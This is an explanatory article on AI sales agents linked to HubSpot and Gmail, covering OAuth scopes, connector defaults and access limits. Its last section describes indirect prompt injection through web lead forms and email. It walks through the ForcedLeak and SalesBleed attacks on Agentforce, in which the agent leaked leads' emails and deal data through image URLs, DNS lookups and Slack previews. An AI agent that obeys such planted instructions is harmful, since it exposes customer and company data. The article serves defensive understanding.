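# AI agents for sales work: how they connect to CRM and email accounts, and the security risks of giving them access

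## What is a sales-workflow agent, and how does it work?

A sales-workflow agent is a language model that can use a company's customer records and email to carry out sales tasks, such as looking up a customer, updating a record, or drafting and sending a message. It is called an agent because it works in a loop, in which it chooses a software tool, reads the result, and chooses again until the task is complete. Manus, a general-purpose agent, and Claude, Anthropic's assistant, can both work this way when a business connects them to HubSpot and Gmail. Salesforce sells its own agents, called Agentforce, which work inside its customer database.

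Vendors use the word "agent" loosely, so an outside definition is useful. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) catalogued 30 products as they stood at the end of 2025. To be included, a product had to accept a broadly stated goal without step-by-step instructions, make at least three tool calls on its own, and choose which tools to use. It also had to be able to change things in the outside world, which rules out chatbots that only answer questions.

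### The CRM and the inbox

The customer database is called a customer relationship management system, or CRM. HubSpot's *Manage your CRM database* uses the example of an invented customer, John Doe, whose contact record includes his email address. HubSpot links this to a company record for his employer, Orange Inc. When John seems likely to buy, a salesperson can add a deal, which records the amount, owner and current stage of one possible sale. A timeline on John's contact record shows his emails and calls with the seller.

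A CRM also holds leads, which are possible customers whom nobody has yet judged worth pursuing. Many leads arrive automatically when a visitor fills in a form on the company's website, so customers and strangers wrote a good part of the text in a typical CRM. According to HubSpot's *How to use objects for business processes*, HubSpot recognises duplicate contacts by their email address and duplicate companies by their internet domain. An address ending in acme.com is therefore enough to connect an unknown sender to a known company.

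According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *What Wholesale and Manufacturing Sales Representatives Do*, sales representatives contact customers, explain products, negotiate prices and answer questions. They do much of this by email, with the CRM open alongside. Before replying to someone, the representative looks up who the person is and whether a deal is open. Afterwards, somebody has to record what was said, move the deal to its next stage and remember to follow up.

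Vendors offer to take over this clerical work. Salesforce's *State of Sales* (2026) surveyed 4,050 sales staff in 22 countries and found that representatives spent 40% of an average week selling and 60% on everything else. The 60% slightly overstates the case for automation, because it includes prospecting (finding and approaching new customers), which many salespeople would call the start of a sale. Among respondents, 54% said their sales teams already used agents, and another 34% expected to within two years. Salesforce sells such agents, and the responses date from August and September 2025.

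### How the agent reaches the accounts

A language model only produces text, so an agent needs a connector to act in HubSpot or Gmail. A connector is the component that lets the agent use an outside account. Many connectors now follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard by which a service offers tools and data to an agent. The Model Context Protocol project compares it to a USB-C port, because a service that supports the standard can connect to any assistant that also supports it. Staufer and colleagues found MCP support in 20 of the 30 products they examined. HubSpot runs an MCP server, and its app marketplace entry, *Manus MCP Connector*, describes the Manus connector as a gateway to that server.

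The user authorises the connection through OAuth, a standard that lets an application use an account without receiving the password. Connecting Manus to HubSpot this way takes a minute. The user clicks "Connect" in Manus, chooses an account on a HubSpot page, and reviews and accepts the permissions. HubSpot then issues an access token, a credential that the connector sends with each request. Google also uses OAuth for Gmail. Each token carries one or more scopes, which are named permissions such as reading or sending mail. Access tokens expire, so the application can also obtain a refresh token, a longer-lived credential that it exchanges for new access tokens. This can keep the connection working long after the user has closed the page.

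The user grants access once, for the account, and later tasks use the same grant even if they don't need all of it. According to *Connectors*, Manus' documentation for developers who start tasks from their own software, a task that names no connectors and belongs to no project starts with whichever ones the user has enabled by default. An agent asked only about HubSpot may therefore start with Gmail's tools available too.

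### One request, step by step

Manus's guide to its HubSpot connector includes a sample request in which a user asks for a summary of all their deals that close this month, with the name, amount and stage of each. The user also asks Manus to draft a short, personal follow-up to the primary contact on each deal and to save the summary as a document for the team.

*Context Engineering for AI Agents* (Ji, 2025), by one of the builders of Manus, describes how Manus handles a request like this. The model receives a text called the context, which contains the request, descriptions of the available tools and a record of everything done so far. It replies with a short structured instruction that names a tool and supplies the inputs. Manus's software carries out the instruction and adds the result to the end of the context. The model then reads the whole context again and produces the next instruction.

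Manus's guide shows the sample task in three stages: retrieving the deals, finding the contacts and drafting the emails. HubSpot's published list of tools for its MCP server is enough to fill in a plausible sequence of calls.

1. The request says "my deals", so the model needs to establish whose deals these are. It calls `get_user_details`, and HubSpot returns the identity of the person who authorised the connection.
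2. The model calls `search_crm_objects`, asking for deals that belong to this person and have a closing date in the current month. HubSpot sends back the matching records as text, at most 200 to a page.
3. These records give the amounts and stages but may say little about the people involved. The model looks for the contacts linked to each deal and fetches their details with `get_crm_objects`. Where a deal has several contacts, it has to work out which is the primary one.
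4. A personal follow-up needs something to refer to. The model may now request the notes or past emails on a deal, if the user's permissions and HubSpot's settings allow it.
5. With this material in the context, the model writes the summaries and the emails, and calls a tool that saves them in a file.

Manus's screenshots show a single finished document with a table of deals and the drafted emails. Customers receive nothing until a representative reads the drafts and sends them. HubSpot's marketplace entry describes a variation in which Manus writes the drafts through Gmail and saves the summary to Google Docs, so the task involves two more accounts.

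The model chooses each of the five steps above after reading the result of the previous one, rather than following a programmed sequence, so on another day it might take a different route to the same document. Agents are useful because they can adapt in this way. If a search fails because the model named a field that does not exist, the error message goes into the context and the model can correct the name in its next call. Ji recommends keeping failed steps in the context, because a model that can still see them is less likely to repeat them.

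The loop also has drawbacks. Ji put the average Manus task at around 50 tool calls in July 2025, and the model takes in about 100 tokens (fragments of words) for every one it writes, since it rereads the growing context at each turn. Over a task this long, the model can lose track of the goal. Manus counters this by keeping a to-do list in a file and rewriting it as the work goes on, which keeps the goal in the most recent part of the context. Ji also describes a weakness with repetitive batches, azkind of work very similar to writing 20 follow-up emails. When Manus reviewed 20 CVs in a row, it often copied its own earlier steps, and the results drifted.

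A request that changes the CRM takes one more turn, an approval step, in which the agent must wait for a person. HubSpot's tool for creating and updating records, `manage_crm_objects`, summarizes the proposed changes and requires the user to confirm them. Manus's guide shows an approval step before the agent creates a new contact and deal.

### Priya from acme.com

In the sample request, a person asks for something and the agent does it. Manus' *A HubSpot-powered CRM inside Gmail changed how one sales team follows up* (3 June 2026) describes a different arrangement, in which the head of an unnamed sales team used Manus to bring HubSpot's information into Gmail and Slack, the team's chat service. Meta owned Manus at the time. AsiaOne's *AI startup Manus to resume independent operations as deal with Meta unwinds* (2026) covers Manus' announcement that August that it would become independent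 again.

For example, a sales team might get an email from Priya, who works at acme.com. Before replying, the team needs to know whether she is already in HubSpot, whether Acme is a company they were hoping to sell to, whether a deal is open, and who manages the account. This information is in HubSpot, but a representative reading the email in Gmail would have to look it up.

With this workflow, the representative doesn't have to look Priya up in HubSpot. Manus helped the team choose the HubSpot fields that matter when replying, and created a database that holds a synchronised copy of them. When Priya's message comes in, the system looks up her address in this database and, if it finds Acme there, labels the message. The labels in Manus's illustration are "Paying Customer" and "Active Lead". Clicking the label opens a browser extension that shows Priya's details next to her email. If Acme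 is an important prospect and has no owner, a bot posts an alert in Slack so that someone can take on the account. A person then writes the reply.

Much of this work is probably done by software that an agent wrote earlier, rather than by an agent handling mail as it arrives. Such software follows fixed rules and contains no language model. An agent can also act live in the accounts, as in the sample request, with the model choosing every step. A fixed rule for Priya's email would take the part of her address after the @ sign, look it up in a table and attach the matching label. It would do the same every time, whatever she had written, and would miss her if she wrote from a private address. A live agent might recognise her from her signature and notice that she is writing to cancel her contract, but it could also misread her email and do something nobody had planned for.

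By this division, the browser extension is clearly software that Manus built. It loads and displays a record, using a login site and authorisation process that Manus also made. The Slack bot seems to be built software too, since Manus describes building it to send notifications about incoming enterprise leads. But Manus does not explain how the bot recognises a "high-fit" company. A simple rule is enough if HubSpot has a field for this, but if a model makes the judgement, part of the alert system is live. The database is similarly unclear. Manus created it, but some process has to keep copying changes from HubSpot, and Manus does not explain what does the copying or how often. If the copying is infrequent, the database could show Priya's deal as open a day after it closed.

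The labelling is the hardest part to classify. Manus writes of "custom rules", which suggests a fixed program, but it also says the team used Manus "to automatically tag emails according to those rules". This could mean that the agent wrote the program or that it goes through the mail and applies the rules itself. The representative sees the same label either way, but the difference matters a lot for security. A short script would handle an address, whereas a language model with access to company accounts may be reading whatever a stranger sends. A business that commissions something similar should ask which it is getting.

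The account gives little evidence that the workflow helps. Its pictures are mock-ups, and it gives no figures for time saved, speed of reply or deals won. Part of the idea was already available in HubSpot's own extension, which brings the CRM and HubSpot's AI assistant into Gmail, according to the Chrome Web Store's *HubSpot Sales* page. Manus added a version fitted to one team's labels and alerts, apparently without a developer.

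### Other kinds of product

Manus is a general assistant, which means it starts outside the CRM and reaches it through connectors. Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT are the best-known assistants of this kind, and a person usually starts each task by typing a request. Agentforce and HubSpot's Breeze agents run inside the CRM instead. Staff set one up in advance by choosing its instructions, its permitted actions and the event that starts it, such as a change to a record. It can then run unattended, like the fixed software in the Priya example, but a model still chooses what it does. Staufer and colleagues found that Breeze requires approval for actions by default, but agents started by an automatic trigger can work in the background without it. Other tools automate outreach, writing to leads in bulk and passing on the ones who answer. Salesforce reports that its own agents contacted 130,000 neglected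 leads in four months and created 3,200 opportunities, or about one for every 40 leads. An opportunity is a possible sale, and Salesforce does not report how many became actual sales or how many opportunities an ordinary mailing to the same leads would have produced. Manus advertises that it can take a team "from prospect list to closed deal in a single prompt", but its two worked examples stop well before a deal, one at a document of drafts and the other at a label on Priya's email.

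## What access does the agent get to HubSpot and Gmail?

An agent gets most of its access when a user clicks "Connect" and accepts a short list of permissions worded in general terms. To know what the list covers, the user would have to look up the scopes behind it, the tools that use those scopes, and their own rights in the account.

### From the Connect button to the stored tokens

Manus documents the steps a user sees when connecting HubSpot. The rest of the process follows the usual OAuth pattern, which Google and HubSpot document for developers.

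1. The user clicks "Connect" in Manus's settings. Manus sends the browser to HubSpot with a link that identifies Manus and the access it wants.
2. On HubSpot's own site, the user signs in, chooses an account and reviews the permissions, which Manus summarises as reading and writing CRM records, activities and campaign data.
3. The user clicks "Connect app". HubSpot sends the browser back to Manus with an authorization code, a temporary voucher that gives no access to data by itself.
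4. Manus exchanges the code for an access token and a refresh token. HubSpot requires a safeguard called PKCE here. At the start, the application makes up a random string and sends HubSpot only a hash of it, a scrambled form that is impractical to reverse. It must produce the original string to redeem the code, so somebody who intercepts the code can't use it.
5. Manus stores the credentials and tells the user that the connector is installed.

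Connecting Gmail works much the same way, but on Google's pages. The user can accept some permissions and refuse others, and Google tells the application which ones it received. Access tokens last an hour, according to *Configure the Gmail MCP server*, Google's setup guide for its own MCP server. An application without a refresh token has to ask the user to sign in again about every hour. If an agent can still open the mailbox the next morning without a new sign-in, the vendor is almost certainly holding a refresh token.

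The vendor also holds a client secret, which works as the application's password. Google's *Manage OAuth Clients* warns developers that anyone who has this secret can use the app's identity to access user information. The application has one secret, but each connected user has separate tokens. PKCE protects the authorization code during the exchange but doesn't protect the tokens afterwards, and a thief who copies them from the vendor doesn't need the user's password.

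Manus tells developers that users' credentials "are never shared with Manus directly", which is true of passwords. According to its help centre, however, removing a connector clears all "saved credentials", so until then Manus stores something that gives it access to the account. Removing the HubSpot connector ends that access immediately but doesn't affect data the agent has already read, which Manus handles under its privacy policy.

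### What each Gmail scope allows

Google sorts Gmail's scopes into three classes. Non-sensitive scopes need only a basic check of the app, sensitive scopes need a further one, and restricted scopes need the strictest. These are the scopes that matter most for a sales agent:

| Scope | What it allows | Google's class |
|---|---|---|
| `gmail.labels` | See and edit the list of labels | Non-sensitive |
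| `gmail.send` | Send email as the user | Sensitive |
| `gmail.readonly` | Read messages and settings | Restricted |
| `gmail.compose` | Manage drafts and send email | Restricted |
| `gmail.modify` | Read, compose and send email, and change the labels on messages, but not delete permanently at once | Restricted |
| Full mail access | Everything above, plus immediate permanent deletion | Restricted |

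Google offers no scope for drafting alone, so an agent that saves drafts in Gmail needs `gmail.compose` or a broader scope, and either one also allows sending. If a vendor promises that its agent "only drafts", that limit depends on the vendor's software, because the agent's token also permits sending.

Google seems to classify Gmail scopes more by how much data they expose than by how much damage an action could do. Permission to send email is in the middle class, below permission to read it, although nobody can take back a message that has reached a customer. Google advises developers to choose the narrowest scope that will work, but a job that seems small can require a wide one.

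### The label on Priya's email

The sales team in Manus's account wanted a label on Priya's message to show that her company was an active lead. A program has to read the sender's address before it can attach the right label. The `gmail.metadata` scope is enough for reading the address, because it gives access to a message's headers but not its body.

Attaching the "Active Lead" label to Priya's message changes the message, an operation that Google calls `users.messages.modify`. Google's *Method* reference for this operation lists three scopes that permit it: full mail access, `gmail.modify` and `gmail.modify.restricted`, which is for administrators who label messages across their organisation. The `gmail.labels` scope, which belongs to Google's least sensitive class, does not permit it because it covers only the labels themselves, such as creating or renaming one.

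A program that labels email needs the `gmail.modify` permission, which also lets it read the whole mailbox and send mail as the account owner. This matters most if a language model does the labelling, because software that chooses its own next step can then use that access.

Documentation for other products confirms this reading. Mistral AI's *Google* documentation says the French company's assistant, Vibe, requests `gmail.modify` because the scopes for reading and composing email cannot change labels. Google also gives changing labels as the scope's purpose in the Gmail connector for Gemini Enterprise, its assistant for businesses.

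The Manus workflow may have avoided the problem by having its browser extension draw tags on the page instead of applying Gmail labels, but Manus does not say which it does. Drawn tags would need no Gmail scope, although an extension that can alter a Gmail page can usually read it too. Google also has a non-sensitive scope for add-ons, which are small programs inside Gmail. It lets an add-on view messages only when the user interacts with the add-on. With that scope, an add-on could show Priya's details when a representative clicks on it, but could not label her email beforehand.

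### What Manus asks for in Gmail

Manus does not publish the scopes that its Gmail connector requests. Its *Gmail* guide describes summarising, searching and organising an inbox, and the setup instructions mention only a secure OAuth login. The connector must be able to at least read and send mail, because it summarises messages and, as Manus announced in June 2026, lets users choose which connected account it drafts or sends from. If organising includes labels, it needs `gmail.modify` or full mail access. A business can check the requested scopes on Google's consent page before accepting.

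As of the June announcement, users can also connect several Google accounts and use them together, including in scheduled tasks. Previously, they were limited to one account at a time. A consultant could now give the same agent access to a work inbox, a personal inbox and a client's inbox in a single task.

Mistral AI is more open about the access it requests. It lists three Gmail scopes for Vibe (`gmail.readonly`, `gmail.compose` and `gmail.modify`) and gives a reason for each. The access is still broad, because `gmail.modify` alone covers reading, composing and sending. Google's connector for Gemini Enterprise requests six Gmail scopes, including `gmail.settings.basic`, which lets the agent create filters that keep acting on new mail after its task is finished.

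### What Google checks

An app that requests restricted scopes from the general public has to pass a review. According to Google's *Restricted scope verification*, the developer must explain why narrower scopes would not be enough and submit a video showing the consent process and how the app uses each scope. If the app can reach the data through a server, as a cloud-based agent does, an independent assessor approved by Google must also assess its security at least every 12 months.

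According to Google's *Security Assessment*, the assessment is meant to verify that an app can handle data securely and delete it when a user asks. The tests come from the App Defense Alliance, an industry group. Its *Cloud Application Security Assessment (CASA)* checks web applications in 14 categories against a standard from OWASP, a software security non-profit. In March 2023, the alliance cut the number of requirements from 134 to 73 and required apps to pass all 73. How closely an assessor examines an app depends on its risk tier, which Google bases partly on the app's number of users and its scopes.

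This is useful evidence about the vendor's servers, which hold the tokens and may hold copied mail. Google's description does not mention how a language model behaves. An agent could pass every requirement and still send a quote to the wrong customer or follow instructions in a stranger's email, because neither mistake requires a flaw in the web application.

In its guide to the Gmail MCP server, Google makes developers responsible for handling that second danger. They must screen prompts and responses for malicious content, either with Google's filter, Model Armor, or with a method they document so that users can accept the risk. Google also advises users not to have an agent process emails from unverified sources, but a sales team can hardly follow this advice because answering strangers is part of the job.

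Google doesn't require a review for apps that are for personal use, still in testing, or used only inside one organisation. Its quick setup for the Gmail MCP server connects a single Google account without app verification. A business that builds its own agent this way gets more control over the scopes, but nobody outside the business has to check its work.

### What the agent can read and change in HubSpot

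HubSpot's MCP server covers much more than contacts and deals. As of 9 November 2026, HubSpot lists the following access, subject to the customer's subscription and the user's permissions:

| Area | What an agent can read | What an agent can create or change |
|---|---|---|
| CRM records | Contacts, companies, deals, tickets, leads and custom records | The same records |
| Activities | Calls, emails, meetings, notes and tasks | The same activities |
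| Conversations | Live chat, team email, WhatsApp, SMS and Facebook Messenger | No write access listed |
| Web content | Blog posts, landing pages and website pages | Create, edit and publish them |
| Social media | Connected accounts, posts and their results | Draft, schedule, change and cancel posts |
| Marketing email | Drafts and delivery figures | Drafts only |
| Quotes (in beta) | Existing quotes | Create and manage quotes |

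An agent can also create custom fields and change pipelines, the stages that a deal passes through. A mistake in a pipeline has a wider effect than one in a single contact's record because it reaches everyone who uses the pipeline.

The list of what agents can access has grown quickly. When HubSpot released the server to all customers on 13 April 2026, agents could read web pages, blog posts and quotes but not change them, and the announcement did not list conversations or social posts. Some of the additions involve content that the public sees. Visitors may read a wrong price on a published page within minutes, whereas a salesperson can correct a wrong deal amount before a customer hears of it.

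HubSpot's April announcement describes writing email activities as drafting or logging emails, so an agent needs another connection, such as Gmail, to send a message to a customer. A business would connect both for tasks like the sample request in Manus's guide, which includes deal summaries and follow-up emails. An agent with both connections can take private details from HubSpot and send them outside the company through Gmail.

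HubSpot determines an MCP connector's scopes from the tools that the server offers at installation and the permissions that the user grants during it. The developer who creates the connector cannot choose the scopes, so they cannot make one that asks only to read deals. When HubSpot adds tools that need new scopes, existing users have to reinstall the connector to grant them. This prevents an old connection from gaining scopes unnoticed, but a user who reinstalls to get one new feature may also accept several others.

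HubSpot's scope names can also be misleading. The `social.edit` scope gives an agent only read access to social posts. To create or change them, the agent needs `social.publish`.

Manus's guide says its connector requires read and write access to CRM records, activities and campaign data, and does not mention a read-only option. Clay, a sales tool that gathers information about leads, lets users untick the permission to change HubSpot contacts and companies before they connect, according to its *OAuth optional scopes*. They cannot untick the permissions to view contacts, companies and leads.

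HubSpot also applies the user's permissions to each action. If a company has restricted its conversations inbox to certain teams, an agent can read that inbox only on behalf of someone in those teams. Every user, however, can see help desk conversations.

HubSpot has a stricter setting, called Sensitive Data, for accounts that store confidential information such as health details. When it is on, the MCP server blocks access to all activities and conversations, whoever the user is. Manus would still have access to contacts and deals, but not to the notes and past emails it might use to personalise a follow-up. The block doesn't apply to HubSpot's standard CRM APIs, the older interfaces that ordinary software uses. If the program that copies HubSpot data into the Priya team's database uses those APIs, it could still copy emails and notes.

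### Which connectors Manus loads

An agent can't use a stored token until a task loads the connector that relies on it. When a developer starts a Manus task from other software and names the connectors, the task starts with only those. Otherwise, Manus loads the account's defaults or, for a task inside a project, the project's. It does not load connectors that the user has installed but disabled.

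Manus treats an empty connector list as if the developer had sent no list and loads the defaults, which could surprise a developer who wanted a task without connectors. To start with none, the developer has to set a separate option, `clear_connectors`, to true. Follow-up messages keep the task's current connectors unless the developer replaces or clears them, so an agent given Gmail for its first question will normally still have it for the tenth.

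For example, a firm might write a program that asks Manus to tidy the wording of each new enquiry from its website. The job needs no account access. But if the programmer sends an empty list, and Gmail and HubSpot are on by default, every enquiry goes to an agent that can use both.

### Four limits on what the agent can do

Vendors' assurances about access often describe one limit as if it were the whole arrangement. At least four apply, and different people set them:

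| Limit | Who sets it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The user's rights | The company's administrator | A representative can open only her own team's deals |
| The token's scopes | The vendor or service requests them and the user accepts | `gmail.compose` allows drafting and sending |
| The tools offered to the model | The service and the vendor | The agent has a tool for drafting but none for sending |
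| Approval rules | The vendor, the user or the administrator | The agent must wait for a person before it sends |

An action goes ahead only if all four allow it, so a tight limit in one place can make up for a loose one elsewhere. Removing one limit can therefore allow actions that the others are too loose to block.

An earlier version of Google's *Configure the Gmail MCP server* listed nine tools for searching and reading mail, writing drafts and handling labels, but none for sending. The setup instructions already asked for `gmail.compose`, which permits sending, so the agent was limited to drafts only because it had no tool to send them. The current version lists 30 tools, including `send_message`, `reply` and `forward`. A user who had accepted `gmail.compose` for drafting had already granted the scope for sending. Google now has approval rules that can make the agent wait for a person's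 approval before a sensitive action, though that approval may not prevent harm.

Claude's Gmail connector has changed similarly. Anthropic's earlier documentation described it as read-only. Anthropic's *Gmail* directory entry now lists tools for sending and forwarding emails, creating filters and moving messages to the trash. Anthropic warns there that it does not control which tools a connector's developer offers and cannot verify that they won't change. A company that approved the read-only version would have to recheck the list to know what its staff are now using.

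The tool list and the vendor's approval rules apply only to the vendor's agent. Someone who steals a working token can bypass them by using it from other software, but the token's scopes and the user's rights still limit what that person can do.

### When the user is an administrator

HubSpot and Manus both assure customers that users can view and modify only the records they already have access to. If a sales representative's HubSpot account opens only her own deals, an agent that goes wrong can damage or leak those deals but not a colleague's. An agent connected by a Super Admin, HubSpot's most powerful kind of user, can reach the entire customer database and probably the company's website as well.

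Under HubSpot's installation rules, the first person to connect an agent is likely to be an administrator. Super Admins and users with App Marketplace Access can connect the Claude connector without prior approval, while everyone else needs a Super Admin to approve it first. HubSpot's *New permission requirements for installing public apps* adds that the installer also needs whatever permissions the app's scopes require, and that Super Admins get the marketplace permission automatically. HubSpot advises users who have trouble authorising an app to ask a Super Admin to try. This is a sensible way to get the connection working, but it can give the agent far more authority than its task needs.

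In Gmail, the assurance gives even a junior employee almost no protection. Anthropic's earlier documentation promised that Claude could search "only the email you can access", which keeps the agent out of colleagues' mailboxes but lets it search everything in the user's own, including contracts, salary discussions and password-reset messages.

A person's right to see something doesn't make it equally safe for an agent to see it. A Super Admin may be allowed to open every contact in HubSpot but will look at only a few in a day, and would probably be suspicious if an incoming email asked for the whole list. An agent can fetch contacts in bulk and may do what the email asks.

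In HubSpot, a company can reduce this exposure by having a Super Admin approve the connector and a representative with ordinary permissions connect it from her own account. According to HubSpot's *Manage access to AI connectors*, the Super Admin can also restrict who may install a connector and adjust its data permissions, except for those the app requires. Gmail users can't take a lesser role in their own mailboxes, so the company needs to limit the agent's access there with a narrower scope, fewer tools, or a separate mailbox with less in it.

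## How can a web form or an email from a stranger take control of the agent?

A stranger can redirect an agent through indirect prompt injection, which means writing instructions into something the agent will read, such as the comments box on a company's contact form. The stranger doesn't need a password, because the agent already has access to the accounts and may use it to follow those instructions. Security researchers have done this to Salesforce's Agentforce several times since 2025 through an ordinary lead form.

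### Why the model follows text it was only asked to read

When a tool returns an email, its text is added to the model's context along with the user's request. The model receives both as a single sequence of tokens, and nothing in that sequence forces it to treat the user's text as instructions and the email as information.

Software developer Simon Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, traces the problem to what makes language models useful, their ability to follow instructions in ordinary language. They can't reliably rank those instructions by where they came from. Willison coined the term "prompt injection" by analogy with SQL injection, an old attack named after the language programs use to give commands to a database. A careless website would paste a visitor's entry straight into a database command, so a visitor who typed a piece of SQL could get the database to run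 it. Programmers can reliably prevent this by sending the command and the entry separately, so that the database never runs the entry as a command. The same fix isn't available for a language model, because it takes in everything through one channel.

Developers put markers around tool results in that channel and train models to give the user's request more weight. This makes a model less likely to obey a stranger, but it is only a learned tendency, and a well-worded message can overcome it. Morgan's *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents and Agentforce to Hijacking Attacks?* describes how researchers at Zenity, a company that sells security for AI agents, got past a Salesforce guardrail that was supposed to make the company's agent treat tool results as data.

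A rule to ignore every instruction in an email wouldn't work either, because a sales agent is supposed to act on some of them. If Priya asks for a quote by Friday and wants a colleague copied in, the agent should do both. It has to judge which requests a customer can reasonably make, and an attacker can write a message to sway that judgement. Models' responses also vary from one run to the next, so a message that fails once may work later.

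Willison distinguishes prompt injection from jailbreaking, in which users get a model to produce something its maker forbids. A jailbreak mostly embarrasses the vendor, whereas an indirect prompt injection harms the user, who may have typed nothing unusual.

### Where strangers' text comes in

Sales is exposed because much of the work consists of reading what strangers send. A payroll agent could perhaps refuse all outside material, but a sales agent that did so would have no leads. Text from outside can reach it in at least five ways:

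- Lead forms are open to anyone who visits the website, and the CRM often creates a record from a submission before any person has looked at it.
- Email requires only an address. Sharbat (2025), in *A Copilot Studio Story 2*, describes how Zenity used email to extract customer records from an agent made with Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents.
- Prospects' websites come in when an agent researches a company before a call. The prospect controls every word on its site, including text that human visitors never see.
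- Call transcripts turn whatever a caller says into text. Somebody who read out orders to a machine during a live call would sound odd, but a voicemail may have no human listener.
- Calendar invitations have a title and description that the sender writes, and some calendars display an invitation before anyone accepts it.

Zenity and other security companies have demonstrated the first two on business agents. The other three should also work, because a model is no better at recognising a stranger's instructions in a transcript than in an email.

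An agent can still read emails after Gmail is disconnected, because HubSpot keeps them on a contact's timeline. Text also stays in the CRM, so a lead that arrived in March may go unread until June, when an agent opens it for a manager who has access to far more data than a junior representative.

### The lethal trifecta

A hijacked agent can steal data only if it can reach some and has a way to send it out. Willison gives the name "lethal trifecta" to an agent that combines three things:

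1. access to private data
2. exposure to untrusted content, meaning any route by which an attacker's text or images can reach the model
3. the ability to communicate externally in a way that could carry data out

The third is easy to miss because it doesn't require a tool called "send". A browser loads a web image by requesting its address from a server, and that address can contain any text, including a customer's name. Whoever runs the server can then read the name in its log. According to Zenity, the security researcher Johann Rehberger used this technique against Microsoft's Bing assistant in June 2023. Willison also counts links, which can carry data out if a user clicks them.

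By June 2025 he had collected dozens of examples from products by Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and others. The vendors promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by blocking the route for sending data out. He worries more about users who combine tools themselves, which MCP encourages. HubSpot can secure its own server and Google can secure Gmail, but a user who connects both to one agent creates a combination that neither company designed.

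Manus's two sales examples do differently on this test, depending on how much of the work a model does:

| Arrangement | Private data | Strangers' text | Way out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deal summary with personal follow-ups | HubSpot deals and contacts | Past emails, and notes or fields that quote a lead | Gmail, if the task loads it, and web requests |
| Priya's label, attached by a fixed rule | A copy of some HubSpot fields | Her message, but no model reads it | None that her message can influence |
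| Priya's label, attached by a live agent | HubSpot and the mailbox | Her whole message | Gmail, because permission to change labels includes sending |
| Slack alert about an important prospect | HubSpot fields | Details that the prospect supplied | Links in the alert, if Slack loads them |

The deal summary task has all three parts of the trifecta once the model opens past emails to personalize the drafts. Leaving Gmail out of the task would remove only one way for data to leave, because Manus can also browse the web.

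The result for Priya's label and the Slack alert depends on whether a fixed rule or a live agent handles them, and Manus doesn't specify which in its account.

The trifecta covers only data theft. An agent that can't send anything out can still delete a deal or change a customer's phone number if a stranger tells it to.

### ForcedLeak

In July 2025 the security company Noma found all three parts of the trifecta in Agentforce and used them to extract leads' email addresses. Noma named the flaw ForcedLeak. *ForcedLeak* (Nytro, 2025), a repost of Noma's full report on a security forum, starts with a test of how far the agent would stray from its job. The researchers asked the agent what colour red and yellow make. It answered "orange", so they knew it would take on requests unrelated to Salesforce.

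Next they needed a form field that could hold their text. Web-to-Lead, the Salesforce feature that turns form submissions into leads, allowed 40 characters for a company's name and 80 for an email address, but 42,000 for the description. They used only a few hundred characters of the description field, so a much lower limit wouldn't have stopped them.

The text did nothing until an employee asked about the lead. Noma wrote the employee's request as a salesperson might plausibly make it, asking Agentforce to check a lead by name, answer the lead's questions and draft an email with the results. Agentforce opened the record, which contained a numbered list of requests. Some were harmless, but one was for the email addresses of the company's leads, and the last was for a picture whose web address would contain them. Agentforce worked through the list. When the employee's screen loaded the picture,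 the email addresses went to a server that Noma controlled.

Noma's wording helped the attack. The employee told the agent to answer the lead's questions, and the malicious text consisted largely of questions, so the agent was arguably doing what its user asked. This hardly weakens the result, because companies buy these agents partly to answer leads' questions.

Salesforce's defence at the last step was a Content Security Policy, a list of the sites from which the browser may load images. The list included a Salesforce-related domain whose registration had expired. Noma bought the domain for $5, and the browser then accepted Noma's server as a trusted source. The list also allowed every address on Amazon's cloud-hosting domain, where anyone can rent a server, so the expired domain may not have been the only way to get data out.

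The Hacker News (2025), a security news site, reports that the flaw scored 9.4 out of 10 for severity on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, where 9 and above is critical. The score reflects how easy an attack would be and how much harm it could do. It doesn't measure how often anyone has tried one. The flaw affected every organisation that used Agentforce with Web-to-Lead switched on.

Noma reported the vulnerability on 28 July 2025, Salesforce acknowledged the report on 31 July, and Noma published on 25 September. Salesforce took back the expired domain and, according to Willison's *ForcedLeak*, corrected the rest of the list. It then added a control called Trusted URLs, which stops the agent from producing links and images that lead to unapproved domains. Salesforce began enforcing this control on 8 September, six weeks after Noma's report, according to *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in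 Salesforce Agentforce Risks CRM Data Exposure via Prompt Injection* (2025), a notice from ThaiCERT, Thailand's computer emergency team.

Salesforce was fairly open about the limits of the fix. In an alert quoted by The Hacker News, it presented Trusted URLs as protection against data escaping "after a successful prompt injection". A spokesperson told Salesforce Ben, a news site for Salesforce users, that the patches keep agents' output from going to untrusted addresses. Salesforce did not promise in either statement that agents would stop following a lead's instructions.

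### SalesBleed

Attacks through the same web form still worked against Agentforce in 2026, when Zenity published a set of them called SalesBleed on 24 September. Zenity had reported its findings to Salesforce on 1 June, almost nine months after Trusted URLs took effect, so the researchers had to get around it.

*Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* (Poireault, 2026) describes how Zenity put instructions into a Web-to-Lead submission, which took effect when an agent later processed the record during normal work. According to *Salesforce Agentforceの「SalesBleed」脆弱性* (三村, 2026), the part of Agentforce that handled general CRM requests in Zenity's tests could also read accounts, Salesforce's records of companies. A stranger could therefore use a lead, which anybody could create, to reach records about existing customers. Zenity asked for company names and deal sizes,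 but Poireault quotes its warning that an attacker could have asked for anything the agent's query tool could reach. *Один вредоносный лид против всей CRM* (Antipov, 2026) adds that the agent could reach only what the employee using it had the right to access.

Poireault describes the data as leaving by exfiltration through the domain name system (DNS), the internet's directory of site names. Before a computer can contact a site, it has to look up the site's name, and the lookup normally ends at a server chosen by the domain's owner. If the name contains a customer's company and the size of its deal, the owner can read both on that server. The lookup itself can carry the data out, even if the page or picture then fails to load.

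Antipov explains that the address got past Trusted URLs because the control could only block addresses it recognised, and it mishandled some domain endings and special character sequences. Agentforce could put CRM data into the address of an image, and the browser would send a request to the attacker's server as soon as the answer appeared. The agent might also tell the employee that security policy had blocked the content, giving them good reason to think the company was safe, even though the request had already gone out.

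Zenity found another way to get data out through Slack, which loads the links in messages to build previews. As soon as a crafted link appeared in a Slack message, Slack sent the attacker's server a request containing the data, without anyone clicking the link.

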